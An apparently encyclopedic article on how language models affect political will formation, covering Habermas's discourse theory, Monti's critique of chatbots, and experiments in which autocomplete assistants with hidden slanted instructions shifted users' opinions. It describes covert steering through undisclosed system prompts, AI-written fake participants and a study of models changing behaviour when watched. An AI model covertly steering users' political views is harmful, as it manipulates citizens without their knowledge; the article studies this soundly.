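# Language models and the formation of political will

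## What will formation is and how language models enter it

Political will formation is the process by which people, individually and collectively, decide what they want done politically. A voter who takes three weeks to make up her mind about a tax is forming a will, and so is a parliament that turns a year of public argument into a statute. The term is common largely because of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who usually paired it with opinion formation. People form opinions about how things are and what would be good, and from these opinions they form a will to have something done. Deliberative democrats, theorists who consider discussion more central to democracy than voting, hold that a law's claim to obedience depends on how well this process went. In their view, an honest vote count is not enough if voters never had a fair chance to hear reasons and test them.

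Until recently, nearly every speaker in will formation was a person or an organisation whose words people wrote. Large language models, programs that generate text by predicting it piece by piece, have changed that. People now ask chatbots built on these models to explain a ballot measure, draft a letter to a councillor or argue about immigration, and campaigns and companies can use the same systems to address people. Whether this damages will formation or could help it depends on what the process requires of its speakers.

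### The general will and the sum of private wills

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the classic early answer to where a common will comes from in a short chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), titled *Whether the General Will Is Fallible* in the Standard Ebooks edition. He distinguishes the general will, which considers only the common interest, from the will of all, which is the sum of private wills. For example, if a town votes on a bus lane, and shopkeepers vote to keep their parking spaces while commuters vote to save ten minutes, the sum of those votes is the will of all. Rousseau believed that the opposing private interests in this sum cancel out, leaving the general will.

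Rousseau's arithmetic works only if citizens have adequate information and do not communicate with one another before they decide. He feared factions. Once people vote with their association, he reasoned, there are only as many votes as there are associations, and if one outgrows the rest, its private opinion passes for the will of the whole. He also allowed that the people can go wrong without any fault of character: it is "never corrupted, but it is often deceived".

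Later theorists kept Rousseau's worry about deception but rejected his idea that citizens should decide without talking to each other. One was the French political theorist Bernard Manin, whose 1985 essay became a founding text of deliberative theory. Rousseau assumed that citizens come to the vote with their wills already formed. Niesen (2025) explains in a review of *La délibération politique*, Manin's collected essays on the subject, that Manin moved the formation of individual wills from before public debate to after it. In Manin's account, people arrive with patchy information and half-ordered wishes, and know what they want only after hearing the other side attack their position. A decision is legitimate because they have gone through this process. It also follows that anyone who speaks in the debate helps form the wills that come out of it, which would not be true if voting merely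 recorded what people already wanted.

### Habermas's two tracks

Habermas's *Between Facts and Norms*, a 1992 book on law and democracy, gives the fullest account of how such debate could govern a country of millions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes this account as a two-track theory. One track is the informal public sphere, the open network of media, associations and conversation in which public opinion forms but nobody has the power to decide anything. The other is parliament, together with the courts and the administration, where rules govern who may speak and decisions are binding. Opinion passes from the first to the second through what Habermas called sluices. In the case of the bus lane, it might start as grumbling at the stop, lead to a story in the local paper and a petition, reach a council committee, and result in a traffic order, which a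 shopkeeper can then challenge in court. Citizens influence the institutions but do not rule directly.

Habermas's test of legitimacy for the outcome, the principle of democracy, is demanding. A statute may claim legitimacy only if all citizens could assent to it in a lawmaking process that works through open discussion and is itself set up by law. The test is whether they could all assent, since on most questions they don't. Habermas let fair compromise into the process alongside moral argument, and in practice the principle requires something looser than unanimity. The discussion must have been open and inclusive enough that citizens, including those who lost, may presume the result to be reasonable. Gordon Finlayson, a scholar of Habermas, explains the underlying idea in Logos' *Habermas's Legacy*: people must be able to see themselves, in a meaningful sense, as authors of the rules they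 have to obey.

Sceptics doubt that politics works as Habermas describes. The political theorist William Scheuerman objected that Habermas never showed which institutions turn public opinion into administrative power. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that reasons from civil society steer political decisions at all, and theorists in the tradition of William Riker regard the "equal interest of all" as an illusion. If the sceptics are right, a chatbot that shifts opinions can at most change who wins, whereas on Habermas's account it can also change whether the winners' laws deserve obedience.

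Conversation matters more in the theory than its talk of parliaments and courts suggests. In *Political Communication in Media Society*, Habermas (2006) held that everyday talk shapes the attitudes pollsters measure at least as much as print and electronic media do. He also said that mass media fall short of deliberation in two ways: participants do not meet face to face as people who share in a decision, and speakers and audience do not trade places. A chatbot partly fixes the second problem because it answers the user. The first remains, since the chatbot does not have to live with the decision and no other resident hears the exchange. Habermas's model of mass communication has no place for a private conversation partner with the reach of a broadcaster.

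### A neighbour with a petition

A neighbour rings the bell and says the council should give one lane of Station Road to buses. She says the number 12 loses ten minutes there every morning, and its passengers have as much right to the road as people in cars.

Habermas held that anyone who speaks in this way implicitly vouches for three things, which he called validity claims. The neighbour claims that what she says is true: the bus does lose ten minutes. She claims that it is right, in the sense that the norm she appeals to (equal claims to the road) is a fair one and that it is in order for her to bring it to a stranger's door. And she claims to be sincere, to mean what she says. The listener can answer no to any of the three. He can dispute the timetable, or hold that a road which motorists' taxes paid for should serve motorists, or suspect that she is up to something. Truth and rightness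 she can defend with reasons. Sincerity is different, as an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* points out: no argument can establish it, so the listener has to compare her words with her conduct. Does she ever go to the hearings? (Some accounts add a fourth claim, that the speaker is comprehensible. García Jaramillo (2026), in *Habermas*, an obituary, lists it with the others.)

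If the listener accepts her reasons and the two go to the hearing together, they have coordinated their actions through a shared understanding. Habermas called speech of this kind communicative action. Its opposite is strategic action, in which a person treats others as means to an end already fixed. Strategic action can be open, as in the bargain "Sign mine and I'll sign yours for residents' parking", where each side knows why the other agrees. But suppose the neighbour works for a firm that owns flats along the route. She tells the pensioner about the hospital stop and the driver about emptier car lanes, choosing at each door whatever is most likely to get a signature. Everything she says may be true, but she hides the purpose of the conversation and the fact that no reply will make any difference to her. Habermas called covert strategic speech parasitic because it works only as long as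 the listener mistakes it for communicative action.

Habermas did not condemn strategic action as such. Markets run on it, and he accepted bargaining in politics where interests really conflict. Critics point out that strategic actors need not be selfish, since the neighbour might canvass in this calculating way for a cause she believes to be just. Most commentators also think that Habermas failed to prove that strategic speech depends on communicative speech in general, although some defend the distinction on other grounds. Fuchs, in *Reason and Communication*, argues that Habermas's concept of communication is too narrow. Someone who sends an anonymous death threat conveys a meaning, as does the victim who replies that the police have the message, and Fuchs sees no reason to deny that this is communication.

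These objections weaken Habermas's philosophy of language more than they weaken the distinction as a tool for judging political speech. A listener does not need to settle what communication is to ask whether a speaker is offering reasons she would defend and might revise, or choosing words for their effect.

### When the listener says no

If the listener disputes the claim, the two can drop it or argue it out. Habermas reserved the word "discourse" for arguing it out, where people test a disputed claim by giving reasons meant to convince everyone. From this he drew his discourse principle: a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. The principle covers both moral rules and laws, and the principle of democracy is its application to lawmaking.

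Rational discourse, in turn, has conditions. Habermas named four as the most important:

- Inclusion. No one who could contribute something relevant stays outside. That takes in the shopkeepers on Station Road, and also the night-shift nurses who cannot come to a hearing at six.
- Equal voice. The property firm and the man with the walking frame have the same chance to speak and to question.
- Sincerity, or more exactly the inner freedom to say what one honestly thinks, without deceiving others or oneself.
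- No force but that of the better argument. A tenant who signs because the landlord is watching has not been convinced of anything.

No real meeting satisfies all four conditions, and nobody could verify that one did. Habermas at first spoke of an "ideal speech situation" but later distanced himself from the phrase because it suggested a state of affairs that real discussions could be measured against. He came to treat the conditions as assumptions that people cannot help making when they argue in earnest. The conditions mainly help participants find flaws in how they reached a result. Participants may regard the result as reasonable as long as a close look at the process reveals no obvious exclusion, suppression of arguments or manipulation.

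But the discussion has to actually take place. Immanuel Kant thought that each person could test a moral rule alone, by imagining himself in everyone else's position. Habermas (1998) answered that this works only where people live in similar conditions and want similar things. Otherwise, each person has to test the rule from their own point of view, and nobody can do it for them.

Whether real discussion improves opinions is an empirical question, as Habermas conceded. In the 2006 article he pointed to experiments by the political scientist Michael Neblo. Participants gave their individual views on issues such as affirmative action and flat taxes. Five weeks later they debated the same issues in groups and reached collective decisions, and after another five weeks they gave their individual views again. Opinions moved in one direction rather than polarizing, and the changes reflected better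 information and a sharper grasp of the issue. Habermas thought that small groups could lend only limited support to a theory about whole nations, which seems right. Still, healthy deliberation changes minds, so when an experiment finds that a chatbot did too, the size of the shift does not by itself show that something went wrong.

### What do I want, and what do we want?

The man who shuts the door on the petitioner still has to decide for himself what he wants. He drives to work, his mother takes the number 12 bus, and he has disliked the council for years. Habermas treated such questions as being about a person's own good, which each person answers from their own life and values. Residents also have to decide what they want as a town, and that answer has to rest on reasons other residents can accept. "It suits my commute" is not such a reason. Theorists disagree about how much these two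 kinds of decision differ. On Niesen's reading, Manin thought debate should give individuals the material to convince themselves before they vote and did not expect it to produce a common will, while Habermas expected more from the exchange itself.

Individual will formation goes wrong when a person decides on the basis of false information or a fear that someone has stoked. It also goes wrong when someone else selects the considerations a person sees. That person may reason well from them and never learn that they were selected. People can also deceive themselves without any outside influence.

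The collective process can also fail on its own. Fifty forged letters to the council can mislead the councillors about what the town wants without changing any resident's private opinion. Conversely, a faultless public hearing may collect opinions that a hidden campaign shaped door by door. Rousseau's arithmetic of factions would also apply if most of a town took its arguments from a single source. The town would then have far fewer independent opinions than voters, even if nobody had lied.

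These problems are older than computers. In his first book, from 1962, Habermas already described a public sphere that public relations had turned into a stage, which he called "manipulatively manufactured" (quoted in Fuchs). In *Political Deliberation vs. Social Media Branding in Crisis-Prone Capitalist Democracies*, Hofmann (2023) reads Habermas's 2021 essay on the new public sphere as giving more weight to the crises of capitalist democracy than to digital media. Poorer citizens find that elections do not correct entrenched inequality, so they stop voting. The party that used to represent them can no longer count on their votes and stops representing them, which gives them even less reason to vote. It is therefore fairer to compare a public full of chatbots with the damaged process they joined than with the ideal of discourse, since the latter comparison would blame chatbots for problems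 that existed before them.

### How a chatbot comes to say what it says

A language model is a mathematical function with, typically, billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. After "The council should build a bus", the token "lane" might get 60 per cent and "shelter" 15. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. In the first stage of training, engineers run the model over a body of text, trillions of tokens for the large systems, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. At this stage a model will continue a petition for the bus lane as readily as one against it, in whatever voice the opening lines suggest.

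Post-training then turns this into a model that answers questions. Developers first train it to imitate sample conversations. People then compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with that second model. Developers also have AI models do some of the rating, using written principles, and add many tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. A computer can't check the answer to a political question, such as whether a town should have a bus lane, so much depends on the raters' preferences and the guidelines they work from. The chatbot will tend to sound balanced if raters favour answers that sound balanced, and to agree with its users if raters favour answers that agree with their own views.

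The last layer is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. The operator is the company, party or agency that offers the chatbot to the public, and is often but not always its developer. The instructions are just more text at the start of the input, though post-training teaches the model to give them special weight. Adding one line that tells the chatbot to bring up the benefits of the bus lane wherever they fit could change thousands of conversations overnight, with no change to the interface users see.

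The same chatbot sentence in favour of the bus lane can have different aims behind it, or none. The aim may be the developer's, built in through post-training, or the operator's, if the operator is a bus company, for example. It may be that of a user who asked for a letter in favour. Or the sentence may only reflect a slant that nobody chose, which came from the training text or the raters' habits.

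They affect will formation in quite different ways. A user who orders a letter and signs it can still answer for it when a councillor asks, so the chatbot is little more than a writing tool. An operator who gives the chatbot a hidden instruction is in the position of the firm that sent the neighbour round, except that the chatbot can talk to every household in town at once and adapt to each reply. The slant that nobody chose is hard to fit into Habermas's scheme. It doesn't seem to be strategic action, since no one chose the end. Nor is it communicative action, if the philosopher Paolo Monti is right that such a "linguistic machine" performs as a speaker but lacks the agency of a participant in discourse.

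### Six routes of influence

The least noticeable route is wording. A writing assistant suggests the next phrase of a resident's letter about Station Road, she accepts it to save time, and the letter takes a slightly stronger position than she held. Her own view may then shift to match. Argument is more open, since the chatbot makes a case, the user objects, and the chatbot responds. This route looks the most like discourse, and the doubts concern whether the reasons are true and who wanted them put forward. Covert steering hides the attempt to influence the user. She asks for help with something else, and an instruction she cannot see slants the response. Many people would call that manipulation, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

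False participants are accounts that pose as residents in a public discussion while a language model writes their posts. They can persuade individuals, but they also give a false picture of who is speaking and how many people hold each view, and only the collective process needs that picture to be correct. When a language model gives advice, the user invites its influence. She asks which candidate shares her views or what a ballot measure would do, usually because she lacks the time to find out herself. For the same reason, she is unlikely to notice what the answer leaves out.

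Mediation bears most directly on the question of what *we* want. A model is given what each member of a group has written and drafts a statement that they might all endorse. One such system is named after Habermas, who rejected it. The members still judge the draft, but a machine has written the first version of their common will, and they may never have communicated with each other.

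## The argument that language models speak without seeking understanding

A chatbot could argue for the Station Road bus lane as well as the neighbour can, and perhaps better. Paolo Monti, a philosopher at the University of Milan-Bicocca, argues that talking with the chatbot would still differ from talking with her in a way that matters for democracy. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) applies Habermas's theory to chatbots, a subject Habermas never treated systematically. It begins with what speakers need in order to stand behind what they say and ends with who has power over the words citizens think in.

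### Performance without competence

Monti borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between linguistic competence, a speaker's implicit knowledge of a language, and performance, the actual use of it. Habermas extended the idea to communicative competence, which is knowing how to address others with the aim of mutual understanding. This includes making claims to truth, rightness and sincerity and answering for them. Language models clearly use language, so Monti asks whether they have any competence underlying that use.

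Monti thinks each validity claim depends on a relation between the speaker and something outside language. A neighbour who has stood at the bus stop can claim from experience that the bus loses ten minutes. She can claim that equal treatment on the road is right because she is a resident among residents, who may hold her to the same rule. Her sincerity rests on an inner life. Habermas called the shared background of such experiences and relationships the lifeworld. A chatbot produces the same sentence about the bus because that sentence is probable given its training text. If it adds that it worries about elderly passengers, nobody can compare those words with its conduct, because it has none. Monti concludes that a model's competence is at most derivative, since it depends on claims that people raised when they wrote the texts it was trained on.

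*Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025) draws on the study of how people use context in conversation and reaches a related but more cautious conclusion. The design of current models may fundamentally limit how well they can handle common ground, which is what speakers take each other to know.

### Rules that only someone else can change

A communicative agent must also be able to reflect on the rules it follows, consider reasons against them and change its behaviour. In Monti's example, developers ban a word, and the chatbot can neither use the word nor contest or revise the ban. A council press officer under the same ban could argue with her manager, leak the memo or resign. Chatbots do adapt to their users, for instance by correcting an error that someone points out, but only within guidelines that developers set and often do not disclose.

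Monti therefore uses the term "linguistic machine" for a speaker that performs without being an agent. The category can include slant that nobody chose, which fits neither communicative nor strategic action. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) describes models as strategic in a functional sense, but its main measure is how varied AI debaters' vocabulary became under different instructions about who was watching, which doesn't identify any purpose the words served.

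### Who interprets the user's needs?

In Habermas's view, people interpret what they want in words they share with others, who may criticise the interpretation. A driver might say that he opposes a bus lane because of the traffic. His sister might answer that his real objection is that the council never asks anyone. He can tell her she is wrong, and the argument may change how she sees her own quarrel with the council.

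A chatbot can suggest the same reinterpretation, and the driver may accept it, but only he revises anything. Monti calls this kind of revision monological because one person carries it out alone, even though it looks like a dialogue. If the driver ends up convinced, the chatbot cannot share his conviction, even if it produces text saying that it does. Monti concludes that talking to a chatbot is not the real discourse that Habermas required.

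People outside the conversation may also have chosen which values the model expresses in it. Monti cites research in which these values vary with the language of the question, the context and later training. Some of these researchers suggest thinking of a model as many overlaid cultural perspectives, one of which dominates in a given context. Developers and expert users can choose which one, but an ordinary user can't and has no way to discuss the choice with whoever made it.

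### Strong evaluation

Monti uses the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor's concept of "strong evaluation" to describe what this could do to a whole community. Strong evaluation means judging one's own desires as noble or base, according to the kind of person one wants to be. A driver who wants to keep the lane because it saves him six minutes is only weighing convenience, but he is evaluating strongly when he asks himself whether it is selfish to want that.

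He needs words for this, such as "selfish", "fair", "neighbourly" or "freeloading". Taylor held that a community makes and remakes such words together, in its literature, religion and politics as much as in formal argument. Monti fears that linguistic machines will take over part of that work, although they have no selves to interpret. If thousands of residents think through Station Road with chatbots that favour "efficiency" and "stakeholders", "neighbourly" could drop out of the debate. Residents would then lose one way of objecting to the council's plan, although nobody had argued against that objection.

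The argument is somewhat strained here, because Monti also describes chatbots' language about values as erratic, and erratic speech would not by itself narrow anyone's vocabulary. Narrowing it would require either that most models share the same habits of wording or that someone steer them.

### From value capture to domination

Monti thinks somebody may well steer them. He notes that major political actors are competing to build models that reflect their own worldviews, and he uses two more borrowed concepts to describe the danger.

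"Value capture", a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, has three conditions: an agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; the agent's surroundings present an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one; and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's reasoning. A woman who takes up walking for pleasure and buys a step counter may end up pacing her kitchen at night to reach 10,000 steps. In politics, a resident with mixed feelings about Station Road might ask the council's chatbot, which describes everything in minutes saved per passenger, and come to judge every street that way.

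Monti suggests that chatbots can capture values without anything so crude, since they adapt their language to each user. This stretches Nguyen's definition, which requires an expression of value to dominate unmodified. Such a chatbot is closer to an ordinary persuader. The definition would still apply if the phrasing varied but the underlying standard, such as minutes saved, stayed the same.

Domination is the central concept in Philip Pettit's political philosophy. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, that is, without having to take account of the other's interests or ideas. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never interferes. Similarly, a company that could remove a political idea from the answers of a chatbot with millions of users would dominate those users even in years when it didn't interfere. Monti's example is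 a filter on certain political opinions, in which the affected public has no say. He also counts the models' erratic wording as an arbitrary element, but that seems to confuse randomness, like that of a coin toss, with unaccountable power.

### Which steps could evidence refute?

The claims that models lack communicative competence and agency follow mostly from Habermas's definitions, so a more fluent chatbot would not refute them, and a reader who rejects the definitions need not accept them. The American philosopher Richard Rorty, for example, disputed that people claim universal validity in everyday speech. Monti replies that his argument requires only the relations a speaker stands in when making a claim, whether or not the claim is universal. The claims also depend on some factual assumptions that could stop being true, such as that models have no access to the world beyond their training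 text.

The claim that chatbots shape how users interpret their needs is partly conceptual and partly empirical. The lack of reciprocity follows from the definitions, but experiments have to establish the influence, which might prove trivial or short-lived. Monti predicts that the range of value words a community uses will narrow. Researchers could test this by comparing letters to councils from before and after chatbots became common. A range that held steady or grew where people used chatbots most would count against his prediction. Value capture is also a prediction, and a demanding one, because a chatbot's framing would have to dominate a person's reasoning, not just affect it.

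The charge of domination depends instead on who can change the models and whether anyone can hold those people to account. It doesn't require a large measured effect on opinion, but some change of wording must be able to affect someone's choices, or there would be no capacity to interfere. The charge doesn't depend on the lifeworld either, since a call centre of people reading from a secret political script would raise the same concern. Domination is therefore the part of the argument that survives most easily if Habermas's philosophy of language is wrong.

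Monti calls his project critical, meaning that it should help people interpret, anticipate and resist what is happening to public language. He does not offer it as a basis for regulation. For practical guidance he points to other approaches, such as norms of honest conduct for the use of chatbots or the assessment of their social effects.

### Imitating an effort to understand

Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, compared human and model persuasion using categories that they connect with Habermas's theory. They drew on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. The posts and comments dated from before 2016, so people had written all of them. The researchers gave 13,504 social and political posts to three models (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo) and told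 each model it had one chance to change the poster's view. They compared the replies with 7,254 human comments that had earned a delta. They used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to score each text for nine social intentions, including conveying knowledge, showing trust, offering support and pointing out similarity.

Successful human comments differed from other human comments in two of these intentions. Their odds of conveying knowledge were 84 per cent higher, and their odds of expressing similarity were 58 per cent higher. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often with an opening such as "I understand your perspective", whereas trust was the second rarest intention in the successful human comments. The models also expressed more intentions in each reply, but their odds of conveying knowledge were 47 per cent lower than those of the successful human comments.

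Crowdworkers still tended to judge the model's replies more persuasive. For each of 100 posts, they compared a successful human comment with one from GPT-3.5-turbo and picked the one more likely to change the poster's view. The majority picked the model's comment in 83 cases. Trust does not seem to explain the choice, because the preference stayed about the same regardless of the mix of trust and knowledge in the texts. The workers were guessing what would change someone else's mind, and all three models are now old.

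In Habermas's terms, a speaker who says "I understand your perspective" claims to be sincere, and if Monti is right, a model has nothing to back that claim. The study therefore fits Monti's account of performance without competence but can't confirm it. Its nine categories, which come from earlier social science research on relationships between people, record signs of an effort to understand, and both sincere speakers and imitators can show those signs.

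### Lobbyists, good reasons and books

People also speak without seeking understanding. Lobbyists and campaigners do so professionally, and many democratic theorists accept them. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) summarises the theory of the deliberative system, which the political scientist Jane Mansbridge and colleagues set out in 2012. On this theory, deliberation takes place across media, civil society, legislatures, courts and everyday talk, and no single forum has to do all of it. One part can be one-sided if others make up for it. The political theorist Simone Chambers similarly accepts rhetoric that stirs an audience if it gets people to think, but objects to speech that aims only at their support. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further and criticises deliberation as a starting point for the debate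 about AI, arguing that deliberation fits too comfortably with a technocratic wish to aggregate opinions efficiently.

A defender of Monti can reply that the system has to be able to correct its one-sided parts. The bus company's lobbyist has a name and an employer. He speaks at a hearing where the motorists' association can answer him, and councillors will stop listening if they catch him lying. When a chatbot makes the same case to a resident in private, the motorists' association doesn't know there is anything to answer. This is a good reply, but it concedes part of the original argument, because the complaint is now about missing checks rather than what the speaker lacks. A secret campaign of human canvassers would fail by that standard, and a chatbot whose political answers opponents could inspect and rebut might pass.

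It may also seem irrelevant who offers a reason. If moving forty people from cars into one bus shortens the queue, that is true no matter what produced the sentence. Monti largely grants this in an earlier article, *AI Enters Public Discourse* (2024), where he accepts models as authors that can clarify difficult ideas, summarise viewpoints and bring in neglected ones. They may especially help people disadvantaged by disability or a lack of rhetorical training. A person who adopts a chatbot's argument can act as its "moral proxy" and supply the connection to the lifeworld that the model lacks. In return, Monti says, people should disclose that an AI wrote the text and be ready to answer when others dispute it. He wants stricter disclosure in formal political procedures, where citizens are supposed to be co-authors of the law.

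This resolves the problem when a resident takes a chatbot's argument to a public hearing and defends it there. It helps less when someone votes after a private conversation with a chatbot, because nobody then defends the argument in the chatbot's place. The voter can judge the reasons the chatbot gave but not the ones it left out.

Books have no aims either, yet they have formed political wills for centuries. But most books have named authors who did have aims, and every reader gets the same text, so a critic can respond to what everyone has read. The legal philosopher Delacroix (2025), in *Designing with Uncertainty*, adds that the experience of conversation sets language models apart from other cultural technologies. Coherent replies lead people to interpret the machine as charitably as they would a human partner. Still, the comparison with books weakens Monti's claim about value words.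 Schoolbook publishers and newspaper editors chose vocabulary for whole countries long before chatbots existed. The main differences with chatbots are that the wording can vary for every user and that an operator can change it overnight.

### Do newer models escape the argument?

Chatbots can now cite sources, give reasons for an answer and revise it when a user objects. Monti welcomes this up to a point, because it treats the user as someone owed an explanation. But the chatbot may only be producing more text that resembles an explanation. He would prefer a chatbot that could show which training sources mattered most to a statement, and how. Even that would fall short of reciprocity in his view, because people have experiences to refer to, even though they often explain themselves badly.

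Monti's answer is weaker on the factual side. A model that looks up this week's bus timetable has evidence from outside its training text, even if it has no direct experience of buses. A chatbot can also write a strong case against its own instructions. It cannot change those instructions, but most employees cannot change theirs either. In his account, the difference is that the employee has a conviction that could lead her to act differently, and the chatbot does not.

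Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, offers a way to measure something close to competence. In the experiments he analyses, groups of five AI agents discussed a citizens' assembly topic over two rounds. Before and after, each agent rated a set of considerations and ranked the policy options. The Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies, then checks whether members' views on the considerations match their policy preferences in a consistent way. For each pair of members, one correlation shows how similarly they rate the considerations and another how similarly they rank the policies. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations:

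DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |similarity on considerations − similarity on policies|

If two residents have a similarity of 0.8 on the considerations and 0.7 on the policies, the gap is 0.1 and their index is 0.8. If their similarity on the policies is instead 0.3, the index falls to 0. Two people who want opposite things for Station Road still score well if they also weigh the considerations in opposite ways, because each can see why the other disagrees.

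Across 1,980 runs on 12 topics with 11 configurations of leading models, the discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones. The index rose only a little, and mainly on tractable questions rather than ethically contested ones. The AI groups started with about a third of the diversity of human assemblies. Human participants usually move closer together as they deliberate, but the AI agents moved further apart. Giving the agents different personas did not reproduce the human pattern.

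This looks like Monti's gap between performance and competence, but Flechtner treats the gap as a measured shortfall that a later model might close, while Monti holds that no score on such a test would make a model a communicative agent. The runs also had models deliberate with one another, so they provide little evidence about what happens to a person who deliberates with a model.

### Could a perfect chatbot be a partner?

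In the workshop draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, Stanford political theorist Lowry Pressly (2026) sets aside every technical shortcoming of language models. He imagines Citibot, a publicly owned chatbot that is free to everyone and deliberates at least as well as people do. Citibot would be excellent at deliberation if that only meant exchanging reasons about public matters. Pressly argues that it would still be unsuitable as a partner in democratic deliberation, because partners are equals who share a situation.

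Citibot and its user are unequal in several ways. Two residents can each imagine having been born in the other's place, but nobody could have been born a computer program. Only the user can end the conversation. Residents must obey the traffic order that results from the debate and can be fined if they don't. No court can punish Citibot, though engineers can modify or delete it. Residents also go on living in the same town as the people they argued with.

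In Pressly's account the user has power over the machine, while in Monti's the institutions behind the machine have power over the user. Both can be right, because a resident may be able to summon and dismiss a chatbot at will and still have no say over the vocabulary it uses.

The argument from partnership has limits, though. A foreign traffic engineer who gives evidence to the council will not live with the bus lane either, but the town shouldn't ignore her for that reason. Pressly's asymmetries are a reason not to treat a chatbot as a fellow citizen, but a much weaker reason not to use it as a source of information. They apply more directly to a system such as Habermolt, which Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) deployed to study deliberation in which AI agents stand in for their human users. With such a system, the residents would no longer have to meet one another.

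Pressly also objects to using chatbots even as practice partners. People who get used to a patient and well-informed machine may find their neighbours slow and unreasonable. They may lose the skill of following a confused speaker and become ruder, since a chatbot never walks away. The evidence for these predictions comes largely from other settings. In an MIT study, for example, students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to evaluate its output critically. Pressly acknowledges findings that AI assistance can make participants in a discussion more tolerant of opposing views, but doubts that tolerating an opinion rephrased by a machine amounts to tolerating the person who holds it. Researchers could test that by observing whether the same people remain as tolerant in a meeting without AI assistance.

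### A place for half-formed thoughts

Delacroix also thinks that democracy depends on habits people acquire outside formal debate, but she draws a more hopeful conclusion. Citizens need somewhere to try out thoughts they are not yet ready to defend in public. Unions, religious communities and local associations used to provide such places, but many have declined. Social media rewards certainty over hesitation. Delacroix proposes that specially designed chatbot interfaces could serve as "transitional conversational spaces" between private intuition and public argument. The term adapts the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's idea of transitional objects, such as a child's blanket, that help with the passage between inner and outer worlds.

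The design depends on a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap that more information could fill, such as how many minutes the number 12 bus loses. Hermeneutic uncertainty arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways, and the town cannot settle from a timetable whether the lane is fair. Developers have worked mostly on epistemic uncertainty, for instance by having chatbots state how confident they are in a fact. To address hermeneutic uncertainty, Delacroix suggests "ensemble interfaces" that show side by side the answers of several models with different training data. If the driver types that something about the bus lane feels unfair, one answer might discuss what motorists have paid for, and another might discuss what a town owes people who cannot drive. He would see more than one way to put his feeling into words.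 Communities could also adjust how their systems express uncertainty.

Delacroix wants these chatbots to prepare users for meeting other people, not to replace those meetings, and does not claim that all chatbots should work this way. A talk abstract from the Center for Philosophy of AI's *Conversational AI and Democratic Renewal* makes a similar proposal, on the grounds that people can shape how models, unlike human partners, express uncertainty. Monti worries about the same malleability. Nguyen's first condition for value capture is that a person's values are still subtle or unformed, which describes the users Delacroix wants to help. Whether the interface helps these users or captures their values would depend on who controls it and whether the competing vocabularies stay visible.

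So far this is a framework for design, and combining existing chatbots would not be enough to build it. Flechtner points out that developers train their models on overlapping text and that model families differ only slightly. An ensemble of today's commercial systems might therefore show the driver much the same view in different words, so Delacroix's requirement that the models have different training data is essential to the proposal.

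## Writing assistants that shift their users' views

Email programs and word processors can now suggest the rest of a sentence in grey text, which the writer accepts by pressing the tab key. Researchers have used this feature to test whether language models influence how people work out what they think. Monti's argument depends on this influence but cannot establish that it exists. In these experiments, people write about a public question with an assistant whose suggestions favour one side, and then answer a survey.

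### Is social media good for society?

Later studies build on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In this experiment, 1,506 adults in the United States saw a Reddit-style post asking whether social media is good for society and were asked to reply in at least five sentences. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested a continuation about a second and a half after they stopped typing. For half of these participants, the model had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

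Five hundred judges then labelled the posts sentence by sentence. The control group, who wrote unaided, argued that social media is bad in 38 per cent of their sentences and good in 28 per cent. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In the survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the favourable assistant's users said that social media is good for society, against 35 per cent of the control group. That is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread). The critical assistant shifted opinions by 0.19 standard deviations in the other direction, and both shifts were less than half as large as those in the texts.

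Few participants noticed the slant. Ten per cent of those who already shared the view the assistant promoted found its suggestions unbalanced, as did 30 per cent of those who disagreed with that view.

The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just declared a view tend to stick to it. Afterwards, they asked participants to recall their earlier opinions, and even these recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's view. Because participants were randomly assigned, the groups could be compared fairly without a baseline, but the researchers could not tell how far any one person's opinion had moved.

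### Newer experiments with stronger controls

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including several members of the first team, filled that gap with two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

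In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. A third wrote without autocomplete after reading a list of the model's arguments. The survey afterwards hid the question about testing among questions on unrelated topics. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group was nearly half a point more favourable to testing than the unaided group. Reading the list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of the autocomplete group who accepted none of the suggested words.

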